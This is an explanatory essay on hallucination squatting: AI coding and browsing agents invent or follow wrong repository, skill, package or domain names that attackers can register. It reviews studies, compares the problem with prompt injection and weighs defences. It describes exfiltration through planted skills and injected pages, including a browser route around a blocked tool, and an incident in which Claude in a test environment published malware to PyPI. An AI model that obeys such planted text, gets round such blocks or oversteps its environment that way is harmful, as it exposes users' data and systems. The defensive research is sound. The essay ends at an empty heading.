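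Seven of the 14 skills had a word in their names that the assistant was likely to drop, such as "skill" or "install", and 60 of their 70 trials went wrong. The other seven had display names that differed from their slugs. For example, one slug shortened a search engine's name to its initials. The assistant typically turned the display name into a slug by putting hyphens between the words, and 67 of those 70 trials went wrong.

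These rates are very high, but the researchers picked the 14 skills because their names had these features. Most skills on ClawHub may have slugs that match their display names, and for those skills the same habit would produce the right answer. The three totals also can't simply be added up, because the researchers probably counted some trials twice. OpenClaw's results in the third test are identical to its results for the same skills in the second.

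It's also unclear whether the slugs were registered before or after the test. The paper defines them as unregistered at the time of the test, but also says that the researchers had registered them. The order matters because an agent that tries to install a nonexistent slug gets an error and may then search for and find the right skill, whereas installing a registered slug succeeds and gives the agent no reason to look further.

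Searching gave less protection here than on GitHub. For the three skills with Chinese documentation, where ClawHub's search had failed to list the genuine skill, the researchers' planted skill came first, with more than twice the score of the next result. The researchers had chosen its name to match the request exactly.

The experiment with ClawHub's installation guide, described earlier, also shows how much of the word-dropping comes from the guide. The researchers gave the six chat models the guide and asked what command an assistant should run. The models dropped the word "skill" in 48 of 60 answers. When the researchers replaced that word throughout the guide with meaningless substitutes, the number fell to 17. Ten of those 17 answers came from Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped the word every time with either version, so the guide can't be the whole cause for that model.

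The researchers tested what a malicious skill could do by installing one privately on their own machine and asking the assistant to use it. The skill sent the conversation to their server in every trial. ZeroClaw, a stricter relative of OpenClaw, blocked the tool that the skill used to send it, but the data then went out through the user's web browser. A second kind of skill, which gave the researchers control of the command line, worked in 88% of trials. All the exceptions came from OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, which refused in six of ten trials. It was the only combination that read the skill's programs fully before running them.

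The researchers multiplied these rates by the rates of choosing the wrong slug, and estimated that the whole attack would steal the conversation 96% of the time and take over the command line 84% of the time. No single trial ran the whole attack. Assistants fetched only harmless skills from ClawHub, so the harmful skills never faced its automatic checks, which might have stopped some of them.

### When the user doesn't know the name

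In all these tests the user named a real project or skill. People also ask an assistant to recommend something, and then the model has to supply the whole name. *Skills That Don't Exist* tests this case with 15,000 prompts, a third of them real questions from developer forums. Most of the 12 models and agents could search the web, and their instructions were to leave the answer empty if they weren't sure.

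Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a search tool, but 49% of the distinct skill names it recommended still didn't exist. The study's explanation is that the models tended to invent names that describe a task, such as "text-editor-tool", and a web search for such a phrase returns plenty of results about text editors whether or not anyone has published a skill under that name. A search for a repository, by contrast, usually leads to the project's own page, which shows the owner.

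Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was far more cautious with the same model, recommending nothing for 91% of the prompts. But 81 (35%) of the 234 distinct names it did give were invented. As with Unit 42's domains, each name counts only once, however often it was given, so neither the 49% nor the 35% measures the risk to a user.

The harmless installation test mentioned earlier used a name that Claude Code repeatedly invented. The agent recommended the name again and installed the planted skill after the researchers approved it. This single case shows that the route can work, but not how often.

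### Wrong names and hosts in setup instructions

An agent that gets a wrong address from a document has a chance to notice the mistake. To test whether agents do, Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, altered the setup files of programming projects. They then asked coding agents to set up each project and install what it needed, without warning them about security. They tested nine combinations of agent software and model, including newer models than those Spira and colleagues tested for repositories. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything.

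| What the project contained | Runs in which the agent passed |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| A package name with its punctuation changed, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| An extra package server at an unfamiliar public host | 30 of 90 |
| An extra package server on the developer's own machine | 17 of 90 |
| An error message that recommended an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

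The agents were much better at spotting bad names than bad hosts. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because many companies legitimately run their own package servers, so an extra server in a setup file looks like ordinary configuration. The agents trusted the project's own files, but they distrusted an unexpected suggestion from a program's output (last row), so they don't follow every instruction they come across.

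The good results for misspellings may not carry over to invented names. A model that has seen a famous package thousands of times can recognise a misspelling of it, but most invented names don't resemble anything famous. Noticing the mistake after installation is too late, because the package could already have run its code. Across four tests of wrong names, the agents installed the wrong package 91 times and pointed out the mistake afterwards in 68 of those cases.

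The test with the unfamiliar public host seems to be the closest anyone has come to the situation in the previous section, where documentation sends an agent to a host that a stranger controls. The host was a temporary address from Cloudflare's tunnelling service. Three of the nine combinations refused it in all ten runs, and the other six installed the package from it every time. Bagmar and Saraf planted the address themselves, but an agent reading the file couldn't have told it apart from a vendor's outdated link.

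The result depended on both the model and the software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the public host in every run in Claude Code and refused it in every run in GitHub's Copilot CLI, whose standing instructions tell the model to pay attention to security. Claude Code did better when the server was on the developer's own machine. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided that server in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. When Opus refused, it had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords and keys. Inspecting the package is a good habit, but it helps only if the harmful code is visible at that moment.

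### Browsing agents and web domains

Spira and colleagues studied names on GitHub and ClawHub, where the host is genuine and only the part after it is wrong. It isn't known whether agents behave the same way with invented web domains. An agent that wants to clone a repository nearly always needs the owner's name, whereas an agent looking for information can usually search and click a result without writing an address. That should make invented domains rarer in practice, but this is a guess.

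Existing tests of browsing agents do not show whether an agent would reach a malicious site by its own mistake. *MalURLBench* (2026) includes a malicious link in the request, presented for example as the official page for tracking a parcel. *ScamWorld* (2026) starts agents on a reconstructed fraud site.

ScamWorld gives an idea of what might happen after such a mistake. When agents recognised a fraud, they nearly always cited the page's content and seldom relied on the address alone, and hiding the address from them made little difference. They opened a page with background information, such as the terms, reviews or contact details, in only 88 of the 1,700 episodes in which they detected the fraud. If an attacker puts a faithful copy of the genuine site on an invented domain, such an agent has very little to notice, because only the address is wrong.

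Research agents do invent addresses. The Gemini agent mentioned earlier had the highest rate of the systems that Rao and colleagues tested, while OpenAI's research agent had a rate of only 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once been real pages. These addresses appeared in finished reports, where a person may later click on them, but the study doesn't show that the agents tried to open them.

The models in all these tests are also getting old. The newest are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, and nobody seems to have published comparable results for models released later in 2026. Newer models' training data covers more recent projects, but new projects keep appearing. Software updates can also change the result within three months, as the two versions of Cursor CLI show.

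No one seems to have published a test of whether browsing or research agents fetch domains they have invented. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give the agents ordinary tasks, log every host they try to reach, and look up the registration records of any that don't exist.

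## How it differs from ordinary prompt injection

Suppose an attacker wants the access keys on a programmer's computer. He could write a web page with hidden instructions, send the programmer a link, and hope that the programmer asks an agent to summarise it. Or he could register an address that agents tend to invent for a popular new library and put a copy of the library there. When the programmer asks an agent to install the library, the agent goes to the attacker's copy, even though nobody sent the programmer a link.

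The first attack is ordinary indirect prompt injection, and the second is hallucination squatting. A model that never obeyed planted instructions would be safe from both if squatting is only another way to deliver an injection, but it could still do harm if squatting involves more than that.

### An ordinary injection, step by step

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and their colleagues at eBay measured how often the first attack works. ("Egress" is data leaving a system.) They built a simple assistant around Qwen2.5 7B, an open model small enough to run on their own machine. They put a made-up access key in its context and asked it to summarise a page they had prepared. The assistant's software fetched the page, which contained an instruction to send the key to another address, supposedly for security reasons. A server at that address recorded what arrived.

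The researchers varied where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was told to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). It did so in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the whole key, but in only 185 of 240 when told to split it, probably because the longer instructions were harder for a small model to follow. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user contained no sign that anything else had happened. In another 120 runs, which used harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server.

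These conditions favoured the attacker because the key was in plain view and the assistant's standing instructions covered little more than how to call its tools. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the agents that companies sell would behave.

The assistant opened the page the user had asked for. Its only mistake was to treat text on that page as instructions.

### Who makes the contact

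An attacker who wants to inject instructions has to get them in front of the agent, for instance by email or in a shared document. Spira and colleagues call this pushing text to the victim. Many coding assistants have no inbox and read only what their users type and what they fetch. A squatter doesn't need an inbox, because the agent fetches the attacker's text itself.

An attacker can also plant instructions on an ordinary web page and wait for agents to visit, so waiting for the victim isn't new. Unit 42 has seen such planted instructions in real attacks, according to webhosting.today.

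Spira and colleagues reply that such an attacker faces a trade-off. Anyone can publish a poisoned page on an obscure site, but few agents will visit it. A popular site has many visitors, but the attacker usually has to break into it first, unless it lets strangers post comments. A squatted address avoids the trade-off because it receives a share of the requests meant for a popular project, even though it may have no reputation or links. In the earlier formula, N × p × u × d, the N users come from the genuine project and p comes from the model's habits, whereas someone with an obscure page has to attract the visitors himself.

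Unlike ordinary prompt injection, hallucination squatting relies on waiting for agents to visit an address by mistake. Typosquatters have long used the same trick on people. The attacker can't choose the victims, so someone who wants the keys of one particular company may do better by sending it an email.

### What the agent gets wrong first

In *Silent Egress*, the assistant had the right address but mistook the text for instructions. An agent that goes to a squatted address has already made a mistake before it receives any text, by accepting a stranger's address as the one its user needed. Either mistake can happen without the other. An agent can open the genuine documentation and obey a comment an attacker left there, or open a squatted page that contains no instructions. People rarely mistake text on a web page for an order from their employer, but they still end up on typosquatted sites.

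One could object that both mistakes happen because the model can't tell who is behind what it reads. Lan and colleagues compare injection to the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program with legitimate powers is tricked into using them for someone else. An agent that installs a squatted package fits that description too. The programmer Simon Willison summarises the finding of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, as models paying more attention to the style of a text than to the labels that mark where it came from. Models seem to treat addresses similarly, accepting one that looks right without checking who holds it.

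Although the two attacks share a cause, a remedy for one may not fix the other. Suppose engineers found a way to label every piece of text with its source, and the model always respected the labels. This would stop an attacker's page from passing as the user's request. But an outdated link in a vendor's documentation would be correctly labeled as the vendor's, and the agent would still follow it. If the model had invented the address, there would be no outside text to label.

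In a prompt injection, someone plants malicious instructions on purpose, says Alon Hertz, whose team at Pandex found the unclaimed names in companies' files for agents. In the cases his team found, the instruction can be harmless and come from a real company, and "the danger comes later", when somebody else claims the name. His comments come from press coverage quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security.

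I find no good way around this problem in documentation, because a command reads the same before and after an attacker registers the name it uses, so inspecting the text can't reveal the change. An agent would be safe if it treated all fetched text only as information, not as commands to run. But Tom's Hardware reports that the prompt in Pandex's trials told the agent to build and run a project using all of a vendor's documentation, and an agent that ignored every command in the documentation could hardly do that.

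Hertz's contrast concerns only how the agent reaches the attacker's material, which may still be an ordinary prompt injection.

### Harm without planted instructions

A squatted address can do harm even if the agent never obeys hidden text there. The evidence is best for software packages, because installing a package can be enough to run its code. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malicious updates to popular npm packages, including nx. A script in the updates ran as soon as the package was installed and searched the machine for secrets and for AI agents it could use. The attack led to the theft of thousands of developers' credentials. The malicious code ran before any model was prompted, which is the reverse of a prompt injection. The package names were genuine, not squatted, but a squatted package can contain the same kind of script.

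In another case, an AI agent was the squatter. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident in which Anthropic was testing Claude in what was meant to be a closed environment. Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It opened an account on the real registry and published malware under that name. In about an hour, 15 systems outside the test downloaded the package. At least one belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to analyse them. Sophos doesn't mention any text instructing the 15 systems to download it. The others may have been scanners too, so the incident is better evidence that malware can spread through an unclaimed name than of how agents behave when they come across one.

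A page can also mislead an agent with false information. For example, a squatted copy of a library's manual could say that a security setting is unnecessary, and an agent that believed it might leave the setting off. In the closest demonstration, reported by webhosting.today, the security company SPLX showed in October 2025 that a site can recognise AI crawlers and serve them made-up content, which the AI systems then repeat as fact. The crawlers hadn't gone to a wrong address, so this demonstrates only what can happen once an agent reaches a misleading page.

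The request itself might also carry an access key meant for the genuine service, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. *Silent Egress* can't show how often, because its agent sent the key in response to planted text, and the only requests counted in the runs with harmless pages were those to the attacker's collecting server.

However, most demonstrations of harm from squatted addresses have used written instructions that the agent followed. Spira and colleagues classify their attack as "promptware", meaning input that works like malware by making a model misbehave. They treat squatting as a way to deliver prompts to agents that an attacker can't reach directly.

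Even in the experiments, it isn't always clear that the agent obeyed an injection. One README file (the introductory page of a repository) presented the planted program as a routine check, without addressing an AI. This looks like an injection because the attacker wrote it to get the program run. But genuine README files contain such commands too, and a human programmer might well have followed this one.

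Willison faced the same classification problem in August 2026. He had described an attack on Claude Code, found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, as prompt injection, but a reader objected that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead it into harm. That description fits the README case better than "injection" does, and it fits squatted packages even better.

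### What a perfect filter would leave

In the earlier example, 1,500 agents went unchecked to the squatted address and 600 people were harmed. A filter that removed every instruction an attacker had planted for a model would not prevent any of those visits. It would change only d, the share of visits that do harm. If three quarters of the harm depended on planted instructions, 150 people would still be harmed. The three quarters is an invented figure, since nobody knows the real share.

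This matters more as models get better at resisting injection, which recent tests suggest is happening. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, where software decides which actions to allow. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. In a public challenge, about 6,000 attempts to make an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret also failed. Lan and colleagues, by contrast, argued that more capable models might be easier to attack because they follow instructions more reliably.

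Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could handle one case he describes. In it, a project's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious helper package before the tests. The instruction looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and the danger is in the package.

Pandex's trials suggest that he is right to worry. Tom's Hardware reports that two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, ran the team's planted package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it 30% of the time. The report doesn't give the number of trials. The package was harmless, so an agent that inspected its code would have found less to object to than in a real attack. The models and tasks also differ from those in Anthropic's test, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, there is no obvious reason why training a model to ignore planted instructions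 would teach it to check who owns a package name.

A perfect filter could be defined more broadly than I have defined it, as one that blocks any text that leads the agent to act against its user's interests. That filter would stop the agent from installing a squatted package. But the text doesn't reveal that a stranger holds the package's name, so the filter would also have to check the holder's identity.

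*Silent Egress* included a small comparison of defences, with 30 runs for each. A warning in the standing instructions never to follow commands from web content reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the web content as untrusted had no effect by itself. A list of permitted domains stopped every attempt, because it blocked requests by destination, regardless of what the injected text had led the model to do. Such a list would be less useful against a squatted repository, because a company whose programmers use GitHub has to permit github.com, which also hosts the attacker's repository.

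### Which part is new

| Case | How the agent gets there | Does the harm depend on text the agent follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned page in *Silent Egress* | The user asks for the page | Yes |
| Squatted repository with instructions for AI agents | The model invents the owner | Yes |
| Squatted repository with an ordinary-looking README | The model invents the owner | Yes, but the text looks like normal documentation |
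| Malicious package under an unclaimed name | The vendor's documentation names it | Not after installation, if the package runs its own code |
| Squatted host that only collects requests | The model or a document supplies the address | No |

In hallucination squatting, unlike ordinary prompt injection, the agent initiates the contact and accepts an address without knowing who controls it. Once the hostile text is in the context, the two attacks work the same way, so a model that resists instructions injected through an email should resist those on a squatted page about as well.

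Spira and colleagues are right to call their attack a form of injection, since it always involves planted instructions. But the term doesn't cover all hallucination squatting, because it leaves out the cases in the last two rows of the table.

### When an injected page supplies the wrong address

Suppose an agent reads a thread on a reputable forum, where one reply says a library's documentation has moved to a new domain. The agent follows the link to a site that an attacker runs.

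If an attacker writes a reply that sends agents to an address the attacker chose, this is prompt injection. It is hallucination squatting in the broad sense if a helpful user wrote the reply two years ago and the attacker has since bought the lapsed domain. The agent reads the same words and sends the same request in both cases. A useful test is whether the agent would have gone to that address if the attacker had written nothing.

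The test determines which category a case belongs to, but not how to defend against it. A filter that looks for commands might miss even the attacker's version, because the reply contains only a false statement about where the documentation is. Checking who holds the new domain could help in both cases.

A defence against wrong addresses can also stop an injection, as one real attack shows. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. A hostile page led the model to follow a series of links, and the model's choice of links spelled out the information. This was injection by the test above, because the page supplied every address. Anthropic fixed it by stopping the fetch tool from following links found on pages it had fetched, which also blocks outdated links in legitimate documentation.

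The two attacks can also be combined, with squatting bringing the agent to a page and injected instructions on that page causing the harm. Lan and colleagues mention typosquatted domains as a way for poisoned pages to reach agents.

### How companies classified the problem

The choice of category has practical consequences, because companies use categories to decide which security reports they will handle. Spira and colleagues reproduce the replies they received in 2026:

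| Company or project | Reason for not treating the report as an eligible vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Its reward programme excludes prompt injection, including asking the AI to clone an untrusted repository |
| Anthropic | Its programme excludes hallucinations and dependency hijacking, and the agents tested were other companies' products |
| GitHub | The risk comes from hallucinations and agents' behaviour, and anyone may create a repository under an available name |
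| OpenClaw | A trusted user had installed the attacker's skill |
| NanoClaw | The agent runs in isolation from the rest of the machine, so the result was within expected limits |

Each reason makes some sense by itself, and a report that earns no reward can still lead to a fix. But the replies from Cursor and OpenClaw don't address the mistake about identity. In both cases, the user had named something genuine and the assistant had fetched something else. The user hadn't asked Cursor to clone an untrusted repository or chosen to install an attacker's skill in OpenClaw.

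ClawHub's reply treated an assistant silently turning a request into the wrong slug as a separate risk from a malicious skill getting past the marketplace's checks.

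## Defences and who should apply them

Most defences check only one thing about an address, such as where it came from or how old its domain is, so a defence that works against one kind of wrong address can miss another.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to read the documentation of a new library, and the model makes up the domain invented.example. Another programmer's agent opens the genuine documentation of an older library, which tells readers to download a script from lapsed.example. The vendor stopped paying for that domain last year. An attacker now holds both domains. (Nobody can really register names ending in ".example", which is why they are safe to use here.)

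The answers in the table follow from how each defence works. They aren't test results.

| Defence | Does it stop invented.example? | Does it stop lapsed.example? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching before every fetch | Usually | Not reliably |
| Fetching only addresses from the user, a search or an earlier page | Yes, in most cases | Not with the usual settings |
| Fetching automatically only addresses in an independent index | Until a crawler finds it | Probably not |
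| A list of allowed hosts | Yes | Yes, unless an old entry is still on the list |
| A delay for new domains | Only while the domain is new | Only if the registration date has changed |
| A check on who holds the domain | If the agent can find out who should hold it | Sometimes |
| Approval by a person | If the person investigates | Less likely, because the address matches the documentation |
| A sandbox and narrow credentials | No, but they limit the harm | No, but they limit the harm |

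### Searching before every fetch

Agents usually found the right repository when they searched before cloning, and nearly always got it wrong when they didn't. Spira and colleagues therefore want developers to make the search compulsory. A developer could show the model examples of plans that begin with a search. Software could also add a search when the request contains words such as "clone" or "install", or when the model's plan includes a fetch. The strictest option is a fetch tool that won't run until the agent has searched.

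Even under the strict version, a model could search and then fetch invented.example when that address wasn't in the results. The tool should also check that the address was in the results or in the user's request.

With that check, the attacker has to get invented.example into the search results. This may be hard on the open web, but it was easy on ClawHub, where the researchers' planted skills came first. The agent also can't learn from a search which of two projects with the same name the user meant.

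Searching gives little protection against lapsed.example, because an agent that searches for the library finds the genuine documentation and reads the bad address there. If it then searches for lapsed.example, it may find the attacker's page or old tutorials that recommend the domain.

Searching before fetching adds a tool call and a short wait. Failed searches are a bigger problem, because a model may fall back on its memory, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it had to list brands' domains and its searches timed out. A safe tool would block the fetch when the search fails, which would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Developers would also have to exempt addresses that users supply, since a public search engine can't find a company's internal pages.

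### Fetching only addresses the model didn't make up

Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that are already in the conversation. *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, gives the rules as they stood once Claude Opus 5.5 was available. An address doesn't count if it appears only in Claude's own output or only in the developer's standing instructions. If the user names a page without giving its address and the search tool is on, Claude searches for the page first.

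This rule stops the agent from fetching invented.example, which exists only in the model's output, but not lapsed.example, which the agent read on a page it fetched from the vendor's own documentation. The rule doesn't require the agent to check who holds the domain now.

Developers can make the rule stricter with a setting called url_sources, which lets them exclude links found on fetched pages. Anthropic didn't list this setting in its documentation when Claude Opus 4.8 was current. With those links excluded, the tool would refuse to fetch lapsed.example unless a search also returned it. However, the agent could no longer follow most links in an llms.txt file, and sites publish these files mainly so that agents can follow the links.

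An invented address can also get past the default rule. The fetch tool accepts addresses that appear in results from the developer's tools, even when those results repeat text that Claude wrote. If Claude puts invented.example into a command and the error message quotes it, the fetch tool will then accept that address. Anthropic warns developers about this and explains how to exclude such tools. A user can cause the same problem by copying an address from one of Claude's answers and asking Claude to open it.

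Willison (2025) objected to the rule soon after Anthropic introduced the tool. Many applications insert text from outside sources into messages labelled as the user's, so an address in such a message may come from a stranger.

Anthropic designed the rule to keep private data from leaking through addresses, not to prevent squatting, and told developers that some risk remained. The tool now also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the key appeared in the standing instructions or in the text of the user's message. A page therefore can't easily get the tool to send a key that the agent found in a file. But an agent with a command line can still use it to download the script from lapsed.example.

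### Fetching only addresses that were already public

OpenAI uses an index of public web addresses, which a crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT fetches a page automatically, the software checks whether the exact address is in the index. If it isn't, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI reasons that an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data.

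At first, invented.example will fail this check. The attacker can publish links to it and wait for the crawler to index it, but the check covers the whole address, so the attacker has to predict the path as well. If the model sometimes writes /docs/install and sometimes /guide/setup, the attacker needs both paths in the index.

The address at lapsed.example has been on a public page for years, so the crawler has probably seen it. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a dead link counts as seen, or whether an address leaves the index when its domain changes owner. If old entries stay in the index, the lapsed.example address passes the check because it used to be genuine.

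Letting the agent open lapsed.example would be consistent with what OpenAI claims for the check. OpenAI states that the check protects only against leaks through the address itself, and that a page may still be misleading or contain harmful instructions.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement but notes that small leaks remain possible. It also points out that a company may not apply a protection everywhere. OpenAI, for example, had left an earlier version out of its macOS and iOS apps.

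OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) and says it also covers its Atlas browser and Deep Research agent. When information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, the software asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. This could help against a squatted host that only collects data.

Few agent developers can afford to crawl the web, so most would have to buy access to someone else's index. Private and very new pages also cause false alarms because the crawler hasn't reached them.

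### Lists of allowed hosts

A developer can restrict an agent to a list of allowed hosts. In Anthropic's fetch tool, an entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, and an entry can include a path, such as example.com/blog. Such a list blocks invented.example. It also blocks lapsed.example, unless somebody added the domain while the vendor still held it and nobody has reviewed the list since.

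An allowlist protects less well on shared hosts such as github.com, because an entry for the host also admits squatted repositories. A developer could allow only one owner's path in the fetch tool, but that wouldn't restrict a git command on the command line. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but makes a different domain, so Anthropic recommends using only plain Latin characters in the list. The software also has to check every host in a chain of redirects, not just the one in the original address.

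OpenAI decided that such lists weren't enough for ChatGPT, because people visit far more sites than a short list can hold, and people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through warnings. That is a good argument for a general assistant, but an agent with a narrow job, such as keeping one product's manual up to date, may need only five or ten hosts. For that agent, a list is probably the best protection against wrong domains.

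### Waiting before trusting a new domain

An agent's software could check a domain's registration date and refuse any domain less than, say, 30 days old. This would give security companies time to find malicious sites. Unit 42 saw attackers put up harmful content within hours of registration, so even a short delay would have blocked the first visits.

An attacker can wait too, and waiting a month costs nothing extra because the registration fee covers a year. The site imitating the Emirati bank had been running for nearly a year when Unit 42's system produced its name. Waiting is less attractive when the target is a fashionable new project, because interest may fade and newer models may learn the right address.

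If the registry deleted the old registration for lapsed.example and the attacker made a new one, the record shows a recent date. If the attacker bought the domain before it was deleted, the record usually keeps the original date, so the domain looks old.

The delay also blocks legitimate new domains. A new library may well have one, and the agent couldn't read its documentation for the first month. A recent date is therefore a better reason to check a domain further than to refuse it.

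### Checking who holds the name

Hallucination squatting works because agents don't check who holds an address. Checking the holder targets that cause directly, but it is difficult to find out who should hold the address.

Unit 42 compares a domain's registrar, registration date, registered organisation, name servers and privacy settings with those of the brand's known domains. This can reveal an imitation of a large bank, because the bank has used the same providers for years. A library released last month has no such history to compare against. Hidden registration details don't prove that a domain is an imitation, because many honest domain holders also hide their names.

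The comparison is less useful for lapsed.example. Vendors often link to other companies' hosts, so a different holder isn't suspicious by itself, and the link on the vendor's page makes the address appear trustworthy. Dates could help, because a vendor that wrote its page in 2023 can't have had a 2026 registration in mind. An agent could flag such a mismatch, although many pages have no reliable date and some domains change hands for good reasons.

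Packages and files are easier to check. In the Clerk case, an agent that accepted only packages with the prefix "@clerk/" would have avoided the stranger's package. For a script, the vendor can publish a checksum, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If the attacker replaces the script at lapsed.example, the new file won't match the checksum. The vendor has to publish a new checksum with every release, and the agent has to check the file against it before running anything.

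### Asking a person

Asking a person for approval helps only if they can judge the address. The programmer who asked for the new library probably doesn't know its domain, and invented.example looks plausible. With lapsed.example, checking the documentation may even backfire, because the programmer will find the same address there.

Spira and colleagues argue that relying on human approval is becoming impractical because people already use agents widely and give them more and more autonomy. This is a reason to expect fewer approvals, but it doesn't show that approvals fail when people pay proper attention to them. People have limited attention, and one coding task can involve dozens of tool calls. They are more likely to consider a request carefully if it appears once a week with the warning "this domain is nine days old and no search result links to it" than if it appears every minute with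 only an address.

An assistant could show the user a list of matching skills and let the user choose. The researchers never saw an assistant do this in their tests. They also warn that it might make attacks easier, because a malicious skill would only have to appear on the list instead of at the top. The list would need to show who published each skill and how many people use it.

### Limiting the harm

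A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the machine. Narrow credentials are access keys that permit only what the task requires and preferably expire soon. Both reduce d, the share of visits that do harm, wherever the wrong address came from, but neither prevents a visit to invented.example or lapsed.example.

To defend against prompt injection, OpenAI recommends limiting the harm an agent can do if it is deceived. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose computer limits the refunds they can give. Some customers will lie successfully, but the limit caps the loss. OpenAI adds that software that classifies incoming text as harmless or malicious usually misses well-developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

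A sandbox protects what is outside it. The developers of NanoClaw, which isolates its agents, acknowledged to Spira and colleagues that anyone who can access an agent can take all the data the agent can reach. The sandbox should therefore hold as little private data as possible, and its outside connections should also be limited. ZeroClaw blocked one way of sending data out, but the data still left through the browser.

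These limits take work to set up, and some jobs, such as putting a new version of a website online, need keys with broad access. If a false manual at invented.example leads the agent to write insecure code inside the sandbox, the code will also still be insecure when the programmer uses the finished program outside it.

### What publishers can fix

The vendor is the only party that can correct the link to lapsed.example at its source. It should list every domain, package and repository that its documentation mentions, including those in llms.txt, and look up who holds each one. It has to repeat the check because a name that is safe now may lapse later.

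An ordinary broken-link checker isn't enough. It will report lapsed.example while nobody holds the domain, but the warning will disappear once the attacker puts up a page there. Testing installation commands on a computer that already has the product is also unreliable, as Clerk's case shows. The vendor should look up the package name in the public registry instead.

Correcting a documentation page leaves the old address in other people's repositories and in models' training data, so the vendor should keep renewing any domain that has appeared in documentation long after moving to a new one. New services are safer at a subdomain such as docs.example.com than at a separate domain that somebody has to remember to renew.

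### Buying likely names

A company can also register the domains that models are likely to invent for its brand. Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains for 913 brands, or about 274 per brand on average. The price depends on the ending and the registrar. Assuming $12 per domain per year, one brand would pay

274 × $12 = $3,288 a year.

The uncertainty about Unit 42's figures affects the cost. If the dangerous domains come only from the 87,630 addresses it classed as having a wholly invented domain, there are at most about 96 per brand, and registering that many would cost $1,152.

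A bank can easily afford either sum, but a volunteer project probably can't. Even the bank wouldn't be fully protected, since the list comes from only two small models and other models may produce other names. After a company buys hundreds of domains, an attacker still needs only one that it missed. The company must also keep paying for the domains. If it redirects them to its real site and later lets them expire, an attacker can register addresses that people and agents have learned to use.

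The names that several models produce at low temperatures would be a sensible place to start. Registering twenty of them would cost $240 a year, assuming $12 each. Unit 42 doesn't report how often the models gave each name, so it's unclear how much traffic these would catch.

### Watching likely names

Monitoring the names is cheaper than buying them. Unit 42's software follows new registrations and raises an alert when someone registers a name on its list. It then examines the page and the registration record, drops the name if the registration is harmless, and labels the domain malicious if it finds signs of an attack. In its published successes, Unit 42 had the name on its list weeks before the attacker registered it.

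But the alert comes only after the attacker has the domain, and an agent may visit it before anyone blocks it. The list also protects only people whose security software uses it, although Palo Alto Networks says it shares its findings with other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group.

A compulsory search can prevent the agent from using an invented address, so Unit 42's claim that only such a list deals with the root of the problem is too strong. A list built from domains that models invent would also miss lapsed.example unless a model happened to produce it. Vendors could fill this gap by adding the domains from their own documentation.

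### Reserving names on platforms

Platforms can reserve names before anyone misuses them. ClawHub told Spira and colleagues that it was considering reserving risky alternative names for skills, checking new slugs that resemble existing ones, and having assistants look up a skill's details before installing it.

Reserving names suits ClawHub because the wrong slug often follows from the display name by a simple rule, so the platform can predict many likely mistakes without querying a model. It would still have to settle disputes, since several skills can share a display name and some shortened names are ordinary words that another developer might want. In those cases it could block the slug for everyone.

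The researchers suggest that platforms redirect reserved names to the original project. This is harder on GitHub, where models generate many different owner names for each project, and some of those names belong to real people. GitHub could reserve a few names for each trending project, but it would have to do so before an attacker did, and again as models change.

### Should repository names be unique?

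Spira and colleagues also propose that GitHub allow each repository name only once. GitHub could drop owner names from addresses, so the model would have no owner to guess. Or it could keep them but forbid two owners to use the same repository name. An attacker could then still open an account under the invented owner name but couldn't put a repository called librepods there.

The main obstacle to a rule against reusing repository names is that programmers on GitHub collaborate through forks. A fork is a copy of a project under another account. Contributors often change their fork and then ask the project to accept the changes. A fork normally keeps the original name, so a strict rule would force every contributor to choose a new name for each copy. If GitHub exempted forks, the attacker could fork librepods under the invented owner name and alter the files.

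Unrelated projects also share names such as "website" or "notes", and GitHub would have to decide which one keeps the name. Projects sometimes change their names, as one of the recent projects in the study did. GitHub would then have to block reuse of the old name or let a stranger take it.

Unique names don't end squatting. PyPI gives each package name to only one project, but slopsquatters still register unclaimed names. It would be more practical for GitHub to hold a new repository for review if it has the same name as a trending project, comes from a new account and isn't marked as a fork. GitHub would also have to examine forks whose files change suspiciously.

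### Who accepts responsibility

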